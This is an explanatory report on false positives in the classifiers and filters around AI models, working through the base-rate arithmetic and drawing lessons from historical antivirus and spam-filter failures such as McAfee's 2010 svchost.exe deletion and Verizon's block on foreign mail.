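# False positives in the filters around capable AI models, and what they cost

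## What is a false positive in a filter around an AI model?

A false positive in a filter around an AI model is a harmless request or answer that the filter treats as harmful. For example, someone asks for ordinary help, and the system blocks the request, delays it or sends it to a weaker model. Doctors use the same term for a test result that shows a disease in a healthy patient, and much of the same arithmetic applies to filters.

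The AI models in this report are large language models, which are programs that answer written requests and, increasingly, carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train them to refuse dangerous requests. This training sometimes fails, and some users look for jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. So developers also add filters, which are separate systems that inspect what goes into and comes out of the model and can block either.

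Developers have tightened these filters as the models have become more capable, because the skills that help legitimate users often help attackers too. For example, a model that can find a security hole for someone who wants to repair it can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also warned there that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

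### One request on its way through the stack

Suppose a programmer pastes her own company's code into a leading model and asks it to find vulnerabilities, the weak points an intruder could use. Her request is harmless, but it still has to pass several layers of checks. Developers arrange these layers differently, but a typical stack starts with her account.

Account checks can loosen or tighten the later filters. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic loosens filters for security professionals who prove their identity. The program has three tiers, ranging from defensive work to authorized attacks on critical infrastructure. The programmer should not need to join, since Anthropic says ordinary code review is open to everyone. But if her account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on all its requests, whatever the subject.

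An input classifier comes next. A classifier is a smaller model that scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each detecting one type of harm. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the models on its Azure cloud service, lists four severity levels, from safe to high, in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

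The classifier may score more than the latest message. The technology writer Mike Loukides had used Claude for a couple of months to compile a daily digest of technology news when a filter began to block the job. When he asked why, Claude attributed the blocks to the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in a description of one news site and said that the filter judges the entire conversation. A model's account of the filters around it is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what happened next. The old session kept failing after Loukides changed the wording, while a new session worked.

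A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. In a fallback, the system passes the blocked request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software developers who build on Claude can make this automatic, and the response then names the model that answered. OpenAI sometimes holds a request for a longer check and offers a faster, weaker model to users who would rather not wait. As a gentler measure, Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's prompt to steer its answer, and the user may never know that the filter intervened.

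If the programmer's request gets through, it reaches the main model, which may still refuse because of its training. Developers also count this training as a layer of protection, but it is part of the model and so is not a filter.

An output classifier then scores the answer, often while the text is still appearing on the screen. It can stop a request that looked innocent at the start. For example, a model might write a short program that exploits a flaw to show that the flaw is real. Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits on its Fable 5 model, so the programmer would see her answer break off partway. Anthropic advises developers to discard these partial answers.

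The last layer reviews exchanges after they happen. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would show. It can then warn the user or close the account. At OpenAI, a warning does not by itself mean that the account is suspended. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but that is not a false-positive rate for the filters, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as sign-up from an unsupported location, and nobody knows how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

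### Blocks and refusals

A block is a filter's decision to stop something, while a refusal is the main model's decision not to help. The difference may not matter to the programmer who lost an afternoon, but blocks and refusals have different causes and remedies. A developer changes refusals by retraining the model, and changes blocks by adjusting a filter, which it can do overnight without changing the model.

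The usual vocabulary blurs the difference between a filter's block and a model's refusal. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users experience its precautionary blocks "as a model refusing". Its programming interface also labels a classifier's block a "refusal", so a developer who finds that label in a response is looking at a block.

Confusing refusals by the model with blocks by the filters leads to wrong conclusions about whether a product has become more or less restrictive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Both statements can be true because OpenAI tests the model's safety behaviour with the outside filters switched off. A good score on those tests doesn't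 show how often the filters will block the same harmless requests.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A filter that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can block a harmful request (a true positive) or let a harmless one through (a true negative). It can also block a harmless request, which is the false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Three ratios follow:

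- Detection rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches.
- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks.
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of blocks that were right.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a filter blocks, while precision is the share of blocked traffic that is actually harmful. A filter can have an excellent false-positive rate and terrible precision, because there is so much harmless traffic that blocking even a tiny fraction of it can account for most of the blocks.

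Whether a block is a false positive depends on what counts as harmless, and developers and users may disagree about that. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) described false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its scope, which at the time included virology and toxicology. By that definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question is correct, even though the researcher means no harm and doesn't get an answer. In the ordinary sense it is a false positive, and that sense is more useful for anyone who wants to know what users lose because of filters.

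### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes the filter block fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. Both ends of the curve are easy to reach but useless, because the filter blocks every request at one end and none at the other.

As one kind of error becomes rarer, reducing it further tends to increase the other kind by more. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) illustrates this with made-up figures. Cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, but cutting the first to 0.1% could raise the other to 2%.

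How much a filter should block depends on which mistake does more harm. Google tuned Gmail's spam filter to avoid misclassifying good mail, and by Bursztein's figures it sent 0.05% of good messages to the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam through. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Fable 5 and deliberately accepted false positives. It set the classifier to block a band of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, to be surer of catching the harmful ones beyond it.

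A developer can also partly escape the trade-off by building a better classifier that makes fewer errors of both kinds. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Some of that drop came from a decision to allow more, so the figure does not measure how much the classifier's accuracy improved.

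### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a good filter will block mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, the base rate (the share of harmful requests before any filtering) is 1 in 10,000. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
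|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The filter makes 95 correct blocks and about 5,000 wrong ones. Its precision is 95 ÷ 5,095, or just under 1.9%, so more than 98 blocks in every 100 fall on people who did nothing wrong. Yet the filter handled 99.5% of all requests correctly. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here anyway. With no filter at all, the system would be "right" 99.99% of the time.)

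The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In this example, precision depends more on the false-positive rate and the share of requests that are harmful than on better detection. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only to about 2%, while a false-positive rate ten times lower, at 0.05%, would raise it to about 16%. For half the blocks to be right, the filter could stop only about one harmless request in 10,500. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.01%, the original filter's precision would be about 66%. A precision figure measured on one group of users therefore doesn't apply to a group with a different share of attackers.

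People who judge such cases by intuition tend to overlook the base rate, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the idea to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognise attacks.

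His detector only raised alarms, and he worried that the security officer would soon start ignoring them. A filter around an AI model usually acts on its own alarms, so the 5,000 mistakes affect users instead of tiring a security officer.

The AI example is simplified. Its inputs are illustrative, and it treats each request as a separate event, even though a session, one continuous piece of work with a model, can contain hundreds of requests that all pass through several layers. Axelsson had the same difficulty deciding how many log records make up one event. The choice of unit changes the rates, sometimes by a lot, but the basic problem remains that harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic.

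### How far antivirus and spam filters are a fair comparison

Antivirus programs and spam filters have a longer record of such mistakes. Like AI filters, they sit outside the thing they protect and act without a person approving each decision, and their makers update them centrally, so one bad update can reach every customer at once. Mistakes by AI filters are harder to prove, though. An antivirus company can compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the hash of a known-good copy from the publisher. No known-good copy exists for a request, because whether it is harmful depends on the sender's intent. If a thief had stolen the programmer's code and typed her sentence, the classifier would receive the same text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly that sentence, "find vulnerabilities in my code", as its example of a request that could come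 from a defender or an attacker. Spam falls in between. The recipient can recognise a friend's letter in the spam folder, and the mail provider can usually believe him, since he is the person the filter protects. With an AI filter, the person who reports the mistake is the person the filter flagged, so the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of who she is and whose code it is.

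## What happened when antivirus software blocked the wrong files?

Antivirus programs have several times mistaken parts of Windows for malware (malicious software) and disabled thousands of computers within hours. These programs compare the files on a computer with definitions, which are descriptions of known threats, and remove or isolate any that match. Antivirus companies send out new definitions almost daily because new malware spreads quickly. If a definition is too broad, it also matches a harmless file, usually with little effect. The errors by McAfee, Symantec, Sophos and Microsoft were much worse than usual, so they do not indicate how often antivirus programs make mistakes, which independent laboratories test. They do show how a single wrong detection can cause so much damage.

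### McAfee, April 2010

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, McAfee, one of the largest antivirus companies, released update 5958 to its business customers. It added a definition for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files and hides in memory. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the definition also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file.

Svchost.exe runs many of the background services that Windows needs, including networking and printing. Malware often poses as one of these services, and BetaNews' *One very false positive* pointed out that a definition for such malware will probably have to refer to svchost.exe. McAfee's definition was not specific enough to distinguish the malware from the real file.

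McAfee's program, VirusScan Enterprise, then deleted the file or quarantined it, locking it away so it couldn't run. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (2010), losing the file made the computer shut down with an error message and sometimes crash to a blue screen. Restarting didn't bring the file back, so many computers restarted again and again. Many also lost their network connection.

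McAfee told eWeek that the error affected only companies that had turned on an extra scanning feature called "Scan Processes on Enable", which was off by default.

Many large customers used ePolicy Orchestrator, a McAfee program that sends updates from one server to every computer in an organisation. Normally this is an advantage, because a new defence reaches every computer at once. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, a running account for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online security problems, Bruneau (2010) wrote that the program appeared to have sped up the spread of the faulty update. The program could not undo the damage, because the computers that needed help were no longer on the network.

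McAfee also had trouble recalling the update. A month later, one of its engineers took questions from angry customers, and Jason (2010), an IT worker, described the session in a blog post, *Follow-up*. McAfee copied each update to many servers, so it had no single place where it could stop the spread. Just before 2 p.m. Eastern time, almost five hours after the update came out, Krebs on Security (2010) published a statement from McAfee saying it had removed the update from its download servers for business customers. Jason thought it could have been worse, since the early release probably spared many organisations on the West Coast.

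### Why the repair was so slow

McAfee released a corrected update, 5959, on the same day. It stopped new false detections, but computers that had lost svchost.exe still needed it restored. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reprinted the company's instructions. A technician had to download a repair tool on a working computer, copy it to a portable device and run it on each broken computer. If the tool would not run, the technician had to start the computer in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows for repairs. The tool looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders and then in quarantine. If it found none, the technician could copy the file from a healthy computer with the same version of Windows.

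A USB stick was the obvious portable device, but USB also depends on svchost.exe. McAfee's list of symptoms, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, included "inability to use USB". The company also warned customers not to restart a computer that had reported the virus, but it published the warning online, where many of the affected computers could not open it. Its support pages were slow or down because so many people were trying to read them. Agence France-Presse's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) reported that criminals were luring people to websites that promised a fix but installed malware.

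A few administrators found quicker methods. One of Bruneau's readers set up his network so that each computer copied the correction as it started, which mostly worked where svchost.exe was still in place. Elsewhere a technician had to visit every desk. Steve Shillingford, head of the security firm Solera Networks, estimated an average of 30 minutes of labour per computer.

### The company's estimate and the reported harm

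McAfee estimated that the error had hit less than half of one percent of its business customers but refused to say how many computers that meant. IEEE Spectrum noted that the company protected 60 million business users and that some guesses put the number of failed computers as high as 300,000, which is half of one percent of 60 million. But McAfee's percentage referred to customer accounts, and a corporation with tens of thousands of broken computers may count as one account, just like a shop with two, so the estimate could be accurate and still be a poor measure of the damage.

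The error quickly disrupted hospitals. Svensson reported for the Associated Press, in *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*, that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating patients without traumas in their emergency rooms. They still admitted people with gunshot wounds and other potentially fatal injuries. Reed (2010), in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, reported that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers went down at the university's health system and medical school. IT staff stopped the update before it reached the rest, and a spokeswoman said patient care did not suffer because enough computers still worked. The University of Kentucky's hospital lost about 40% of its computers and switched to paper under a plan it had prepared for such failures.

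Outside medicine, Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars, and the headquarters of the National Science Foundation lost computer access. An industry analyst visiting the chip maker Intel that afternoon told Agence France-Presse that laptops began crashing around him.

The largest figure for one organisation is 50,000 computers at a multinational company. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* repeated it from an interview with Shillingford, whose firm was helping the company clean up. He did not name the company, so he is the only source for the number. If it is right, fixing the computers at his estimate of 30 minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about a year for 12 full-time technicians.

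The false alarm also misled people about what had gone wrong. A systems administrator at Illinois State University told Svensson that he first took the failures for a virus. A day later, the Kentucky Kernel, the student newspaper in Lexington, wrongly reported in *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010) that a virus had infected McAfee's program.

### What McAfee said had gone wrong

McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality tests. By the next day, it had explained that a recent change to its test environment, the set of computers on which it tries out updates, had let the faulty file through.

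According to Jason's account of the customer session, an engineer who had been at McAfee for about 15 years altered the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems, and nobody restored the standard version afterwards. The altered environment hid the problem with Windows XP Service Pack 3. This is a second-hand report of what one McAfee employee told customers, though it fits the company's public explanation. If it is correct, the update passed its tests because they no longer covered the computers it would break.

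McAfee promised to reimburse "reasonable expenses" for repairs. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called this an unusual step. Several security firms had offered insurance against malware their products missed, but firms rarely paid for damage from false positives. The terms Jason copied out in May were fairly narrow. Home and home-office users could claim repair costs and two free years of their subscription. Business users, who had suffered most of the damage, could get a one-year subscription to an automated security check, with four hours of remote consulting. The offer apparently did not cover business lost while customers' computers were down. McAfee's chief executive told investors that the error would cost the company at least one or two cents a share, according to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*.

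### Symantec in China, May 2007

Three years before McAfee's error, Symantec broke Windows computers in China. On 18 May 2007, its Norton antivirus products began to identify two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as Haxdoor, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a computer. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reported that this happened only on the Simplified Chinese edition of Windows XP with certain patches installed, so a test on an English-language computer would have missed the error.

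Users noticed nothing at first. iTnews' *Bad Norton update zaps millions of PCs* described how their computers kept running without the two files and failed at the next restart. Symantec told Wang (2007), in *Compensation possible for faulty Norton update*, that it had sent out a fix within an hour and resolved the problem in three and a half hours. But anyone who had already shut down for the night could not receive the fix and had to restore the missing files by other means.

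The error came from an automated system that Symantec used to produce definitions quickly. The company's spokeswoman, quoted by Liquidmatrix, said the system had run successfully for several years. Symantec had then changed it to better handle malware that uses encryption, and the change accidentally altered one definition.

Estimates of how many computers failed varied widely. China's official news agency reported millions. Symantec first said the number was hard to estimate, then later put it at about 50,000. Rising, a Chinese antivirus company, said more than 7,000 Norton users had contacted it for help. The total was presumably higher, since not everyone affected would have asked a competitor for help, but Rising's count is not enough to determine whether Symantec's figure was too low.

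Some business customers demanded between 100,000 and several million yuan, and at least two users sued. Five weeks after the error, Symantec offered consumers 12 more months of Norton and a copy of its backup software, and offered companies licences for another Symantec product. China Daily's *Symantec declares Chinese compensation offer a success* (2007) reported that Symantec would not say how many people had accepted.

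### Sophos, September 2012

Sophos, a British security company, released a virus definition on 19 September 2012 that caused its antivirus program to disable its own updater. The definition, for a supposed threat called Shh/Updater-B, matched many programs that can update themselves. Sophos released a correction the same day, but one administrator told The Register (2012) that the program that should have fetched it was in quarantine and could not run. A home user could switch off the scanner, download the correction and switch the scanner back on. An organisation had to do this on every affected computer.

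The error also caused Sophos to delete other companies' updaters. In a comment on *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B* (Liston, 2012), an anonymous reader who worked at a medical facility reported that Sophos had deleted the updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other software from hundreds of computers there, so these programs would no longer receive security patches. It had also deleted part of the facility's patient-records program, which then crashed whenever anyone opened it. The reader considered this a threat to patients' safety. The reader said the files were deleted because the facility had set Sophos to move or delete suspicious files. Sophos said that the great majority of its customers used default settings or an automatic online check, which limited the damage.

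iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* quotes the company's frank published account of its mistakes. An analyst had coded the definition incorrectly. Sophos routinely checked updates against tens of millions of files, and its 12-step testing procedure should have caught the error. But a reviewer overlooked it, someone misread the test results, and the test environments did not match one another. Sophos's main call centres received ten times their normal number of calls in the first 48 hours.

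Sophos was still not working on some computers eight weeks after the faulty definition, despite the correction. Ryerson University's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (16 November 2012) told staff and students in Toronto how to recognise the affected computers. Without a working updater, these computers missed every later definition, so the false positive had left them open to real malware.

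Sophos promised to change its testing and to limit the damage from faulty updates. According to Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst Other Factors*, the company planned to make its updater more resilient and to replace the option of deleting suspicious files with a quarantine that lets customers recover them.

### Microsoft Defender, January 2023 and April 2026

On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, began deleting the Start menu and taskbar shortcuts that people click to open their programs. Most of the programs were still installed, but many office workers had no other way to open them.

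The error was in a behavioural rule meant to stop macros (small programs inside Office documents) from using certain core Windows functions. After a faulty update, the rule matched shortcut files instead, regardless of which program they belonged to. Only customers who had set the rule to "block" were at risk. Microsoft advised them to switch it to "audit", which records a match without acting on it.

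The corrected update arrived within about a day, but Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, wrote for Microsoft that the update would not restore deleted shortcuts. Customers had to rebuild them. Microsoft supplied a script for this, though the first version covered only 33 popular programs, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows*. Administrators could add other programs by hand. By 23 January, ten days after the deletions, Microsoft had reached version 5.0 and was still improving the script, even though shortcuts contain no work of their own and are among the least valuable files on a computer. Later versions could recover shortcuts from backup copies made by Windows, if any existed.

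Defender made another serious error on 30 April 2026, but this one was easier to undo. An update caused it to identify two root certificates from the company DigiCert as a Trojan, which is malware disguised as something harmless, and quarantine them automatically. Windows uses root certificates to check that a website or program comes from whoever claims to have made it. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), a notice from Azerbaijan's government security team, warned that losing the two certificates could trigger browser warnings and stop Windows from verifying legitimate software. The notice gave no count of computers that had these problems.

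This time the corrected update also restored what Defender had removed, so most customers did not need a script or a technician. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers on 4 May that they only needed to update Defender. However, Notebookcheck reported that administrators who restrict automatic updates had to check the certificates themselves, and that some users still saw the false alarm on a later version.

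### Why one wrong detection did so much damage

The error rate depends on the unit counted, as it did with Axelsson's log records. Antivirus companies test definitions on large collections of files, but customers experience errors on computers. If a definition wrongly matches one file in a collection of ten million, its false-positive rate per file is 0.00001%. But if that file is part of Windows, the definition can disable a large share of an organisation's computers, as happened to about 32% of those at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school. These errors are not independent, because the same error occurs on every computer with the same file, settings and update.

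Antivirus programs can also do more harm than ordinary software because they have permission to change the operating system itself. They need it because malware such as Wecorl hides among system files, but it also allowed McAfee's and Symantec's programs to remove files that Windows cannot run without. Security software with this permission can cause a crash even when it misidentifies nothing, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024. After its error, McAfee planned to make more use of lists of critical system files that its program must never remove. Such a list would have protected svchost.exe, but probably not the component that the medical facility lost to Sophos, because that component belonged to a specialised program.

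Malware can do a lot of damage while an administrator reads a warning, so it is reasonable for antivirus software to act on a correct detection without a person's approval. If the detection is wrong, the harm depends mostly on how easily someone can reverse the action. Two errors by Microsoft's Defender illustrate this. In 2023 it deleted shortcuts, which had little value, and customers had to rebuild them. In 2026 it quarantined certificates, which mattered far more, and an update restored them. The comparison is imperfect because a certificate is easier to replace than thousands of customers' own shortcuts, but it supports Sophos's decision to abandon deletion.

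Strict settings increased the damage in three of the five cases. McAfee's error affected customers who had turned on an extra scan, Microsoft's 2023 error affected those who had set a rule to block, and Sophos's did the most harm where administrators had chosen to move or delete suspicious files. These customers had taken the most trouble over security, but their settings made the software check more files against a faulty definition or take stronger action when a file matched.

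Releasing the update to everyone at once then turned a mistake into a mass failure. Companies rush definitions out because customers are unprotected until they arrive, which leaves little time for the first few failures to serve as a warning. As Jason paraphrased it, McAfee's engineer advised customers to wait before installing each update and let somebody else suffer first. Jason asked what would happen if everybody delayed. A staged release avoids that problem because the company decides who gets the update first, but it leaves the other customers exposed a little longer.

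The errors were most expensive when they damaged the means of repair. McAfee and Sophos had a correction ready within a day, and Symantec had one within an hour, but these corrections could not reach a computer that had no network connection, would not start or had lost its updater. The time a company takes to publish a fix is therefore a poor measure of how long its customers go without working computers.

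Like antivirus software, AI filters are updated centrally and act automatically. But a classifier normally runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can withdraw a bad version without reaching customers' computers. Blocking a request also doesn't remove any of the user's files. A bad update to an AI filter should therefore be much quicker to reverse than McAfee's was, if the developer notices it. McAfee found out within hours because its customers' computers were crashing, but a filter that wrongly blocks a small share of requests causes no such obvious failure.

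## What happened when spam filters blocked the wrong mail?

Spam filters have blocked legitimate mail for days and even months, often without the recipients knowing. A program or a whole computer usually stops working when antivirus software removes the wrong file, but someone whose mail is blocked may see no sign that anyone wrote. Whether anyone discovers the mistake depends largely on what the filter does with the mail it catches.

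### Where suspected spam goes

A mail provider can reject a suspicious message, put it in the recipient's junk folder, hold it in a quarantine that an administrator controls, or delete it without telling anyone.

| Action | What the sender learns | What the recipient learns | How to recover the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Usually gets an automatic notice, called a bounce | Nothing | The sender sends it again |
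| Junk folder | Nothing | Can find it by looking | The recipient moves it to the inbox |
| Quarantine | Usually nothing | Depends on the organisation's settings | An administrator, or sometimes the recipient, releases it |
| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody knows to try |

When an email provider wrongly rejects a message, the sender learns of the error, not the provider's customer. Over a weekend in November 2026, Microsoft's free email services, Outlook.com and Hotmail, rejected good mail from many small organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, pieced together what happened from Microsoft's notice and outside tests. Microsoft blamed an update to its spam rules, which it then withdrew. According to Microsoft, the fault lasted about 65 hours, but the email security firm MailRoute logged its first refusals a day before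 Microsoft's stated start time.

A missing DMARC record triggered the rejections. This record is a public setting that other mail servers use to check mail from an organisation's domain (the part of an address after the @). DMARKOFF, a testing firm, sent a message from a domain without the record to 16 Outlook.com and Hotmail mailboxes, and all 16 rejected it. After the most basic record was added, all 16 accepted the same message. Microsoft's published rules require the record only from domains that send Outlook.com more than 5,000 messages a day, so a small office without one had not broken the rules. But the bounce message mentioned missing records, so the office had good reason to think it was at fault.

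Recipients could not find these messages in their junk folders, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*. Some messages bounced at first but went through when the sender tried again, so a sender could easily dismiss the bounce as a temporary glitch.

Recipients can still find a message in their junk folder. When Microsoft tightened its rules for high-volume senders in May 2025, it wrote in its *Announcements* that it would first send non-compliant mail to the junk folder and start rejecting it later. Until then, recipients could retrieve wanted mail while senders corrected their records. Small senders had no such period with the faulty update of 2026.

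Companies and universities often quarantine mail to keep staff from opening dangerous messages, but recovering wrongly blocked messages can take work. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they would have to release a quarantined message separately for each mailbox, so a wrongly blocked announcement to 500 people would need 500 releases, though an administrator could automate them. In *MC1134736* (2025), Microsoft described a plan to let users restore messages temporarily deleted from quarantine, but not permanently deleted ones.

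Silent deletion is the worst of these outcomes for a legitimate message, because the sender believes it arrived and the recipient doesn't know it existed. In a comment on *Verizon pays for spam blockade* (brian, 2006), Hector Santos, the technology chief of a mail-software company, argued that silent deletion was also riskier for the provider. He argued that American law protected a provider that refused a message, but not one that accepted a message and then failed to deliver it.

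### Verizon's block on foreign mail, 2004 to 2005

The American internet provider Verizon rejected mail from large parts of Europe and Asia in the winter of 2004 to 2005. On 22 December 2004, it installed new central filters that refused mail from many large European providers, and from China and New Zealand, according to *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005), a report by the European digital-rights group EDRi. Verizon then had about 3 million broadband customers and 1 million on dial-up.

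Verizon's servers rejected European email unless the company had made an exception, according to a report in The Register that Trei (2005) passed on in *Verizon blocks European email by default*. The filters judged a message by the range of internet addresses it came from, not its contents, so they blocked a letter from a customer's mother in London just as they blocked an advertisement for pills. European providers asked Verizon to exempt their servers, with only partial success, and people who ran their own mail servers had no chance of getting through.

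The two sides in the later lawsuit disagreed about why Verizon had blocked the mail. Michael Boni, a lawyer for the customers, told Redmond Channel Partner (*Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus*, 2006) that he believed Verizon's servers could not handle a surge of mail before the holidays, so the company blocked mail from whole regions. A Verizon spokeswoman said the filters were not designed to target any region. Whatever Verizon intended, the effect was regional enough that the settlement set different terms for mail from Europe and mail from Asia.

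Senders noticed the blocked mail first, though some didn't understand why it had bounced. In *Paternalism gone mad?*, an online discussion from January 2005, essexjan (2005) recalled assuming that the bounces from Verizon contacts were glitches until a web search turned up the policy. Another participant complained that the only people who didn't seem to know were Verizon's own users. A Verizon spokesman said, "If it's really important you might want to make a phone call."

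Accounts differ on how long the block lasted. Waters (2005), in *Verizon.net email fixed ?*, told other network operators on 17 January that his company's main mail server could reach Verizon again, with "only a month of email gone". He didn't know whether Verizon had changed its policy or just exempted his server. The settlement covered a longer period, from October 2004 to May 2005.

Verizon and the people suing it over blocked mail proposed a settlement in the spring of 2006, subject to a Los Angeles judge's approval. Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking* listed the terms. Customers who had missed legitimate mail from Asia could receive $3.50 for each of eight months, up to $28. Those who had missed mail from Europe could receive the same amount for each of six months, up to $21, and those who had missed mail from both could receive up to $49. Verizon would also refund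 the fee of anyone who had paid to cancel the service over missing mail. The seven people who brought the two lawsuits would get $1,000 each, and their lawyers would get $1.4 million.

Customers had reason to claim only if they knew about the missing mail, and the block had hidden it from them. A flat monthly sum did spare claimants from proving what each lost message was worth, which would have been nearly impossible. The terms also required Verizon to change its filtering so that more legitimate mail got through, but brian noted that the company kept the right to block whole address ranges again "as long as a serious threat remains."

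brian had some sympathy for Verizon and thought users should blame spammers instead of the providers that were trying to protect them. That is a fair point about an occasional mistake by a free service, but Verizon's customers were paying, and the company had chosen a method that was bound to stop a great deal of real mail. John Levine, who co-wrote a popular guide to fighting spam, told Redmond Channel Partner that Verizon had leaned too far towards losing real mail but had learned its lesson.

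### The SpamAssassin date rule, January 2010

Verizon's filters blocked legitimate mail because of a policy. On 1 January 2010, the widely used free program SpamAssassin began misclassifying mail worldwide because of a few characters in one of its rules.

SpamAssassin runs many tests on each message. Each match adds or subtracts points, and by default the program marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5.0. The mail server's operator decides what to do with marked messages, so a legitimate message marked by mistake might go to a junk folder at one company and be deleted at another.

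One of the tests, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, was meant to catch messages dated far in the future, a trick spammers sometimes use to keep their mail at the top of an inbox. It looked for "20", then a digit from 1 to 9, then any digit, which matches every year from 2010 to 2099. When 2010 began, the test started matching messages with the correct date.

The penalty depended on which other parts of SpamAssassin the operator had switched on. Romero (2010), in *Y2K10 spamassassin bug, 2010 year mails discared as spam*, listed the four possible values as 2.075, 3.384, 3.554 and 3.188 points. None of these is enough on its own to mark a message as spam, but any of them takes it much of the way to the threshold.

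A message Gilbert Sebenste posted to a mailing list for CentOS operating system users on New Year's Day shows how the points added up. It had matched two tests, the date rule and a rule against subject lines written entirely in capitals. He reported the total and the points for the date, so the capitals must account for the remaining 1.8.

| | Same message dated 2009 | Message dated 1 January 2010 |
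|---|---|---|
| Subject in capitals | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Date "grossly in the future" | 0 | 3.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Threshold | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Result | Not spam | Spam |

A day earlier, this message would have scored well below the threshold. The faulty rule added 3.384 points to all new mail, so a message needed only about 1.6 points from all the other tests combined to reach the threshold, instead of 5. Mail with no other suspicious features still got through, so the error affected harmless messages that already looked slightly odd.

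Schaetzl (2010), replying to Sebenste, recommended switching off the date rule and turning on SpamAssassin's Bayesian filter, which learns from an operator's own mail which words appear in wanted messages. Another administrator on the list said the date rule had added points to his messages' spam scores too, but the Bayesian filter had subtracted enough to compensate, and his server had blocked only real spam that day.

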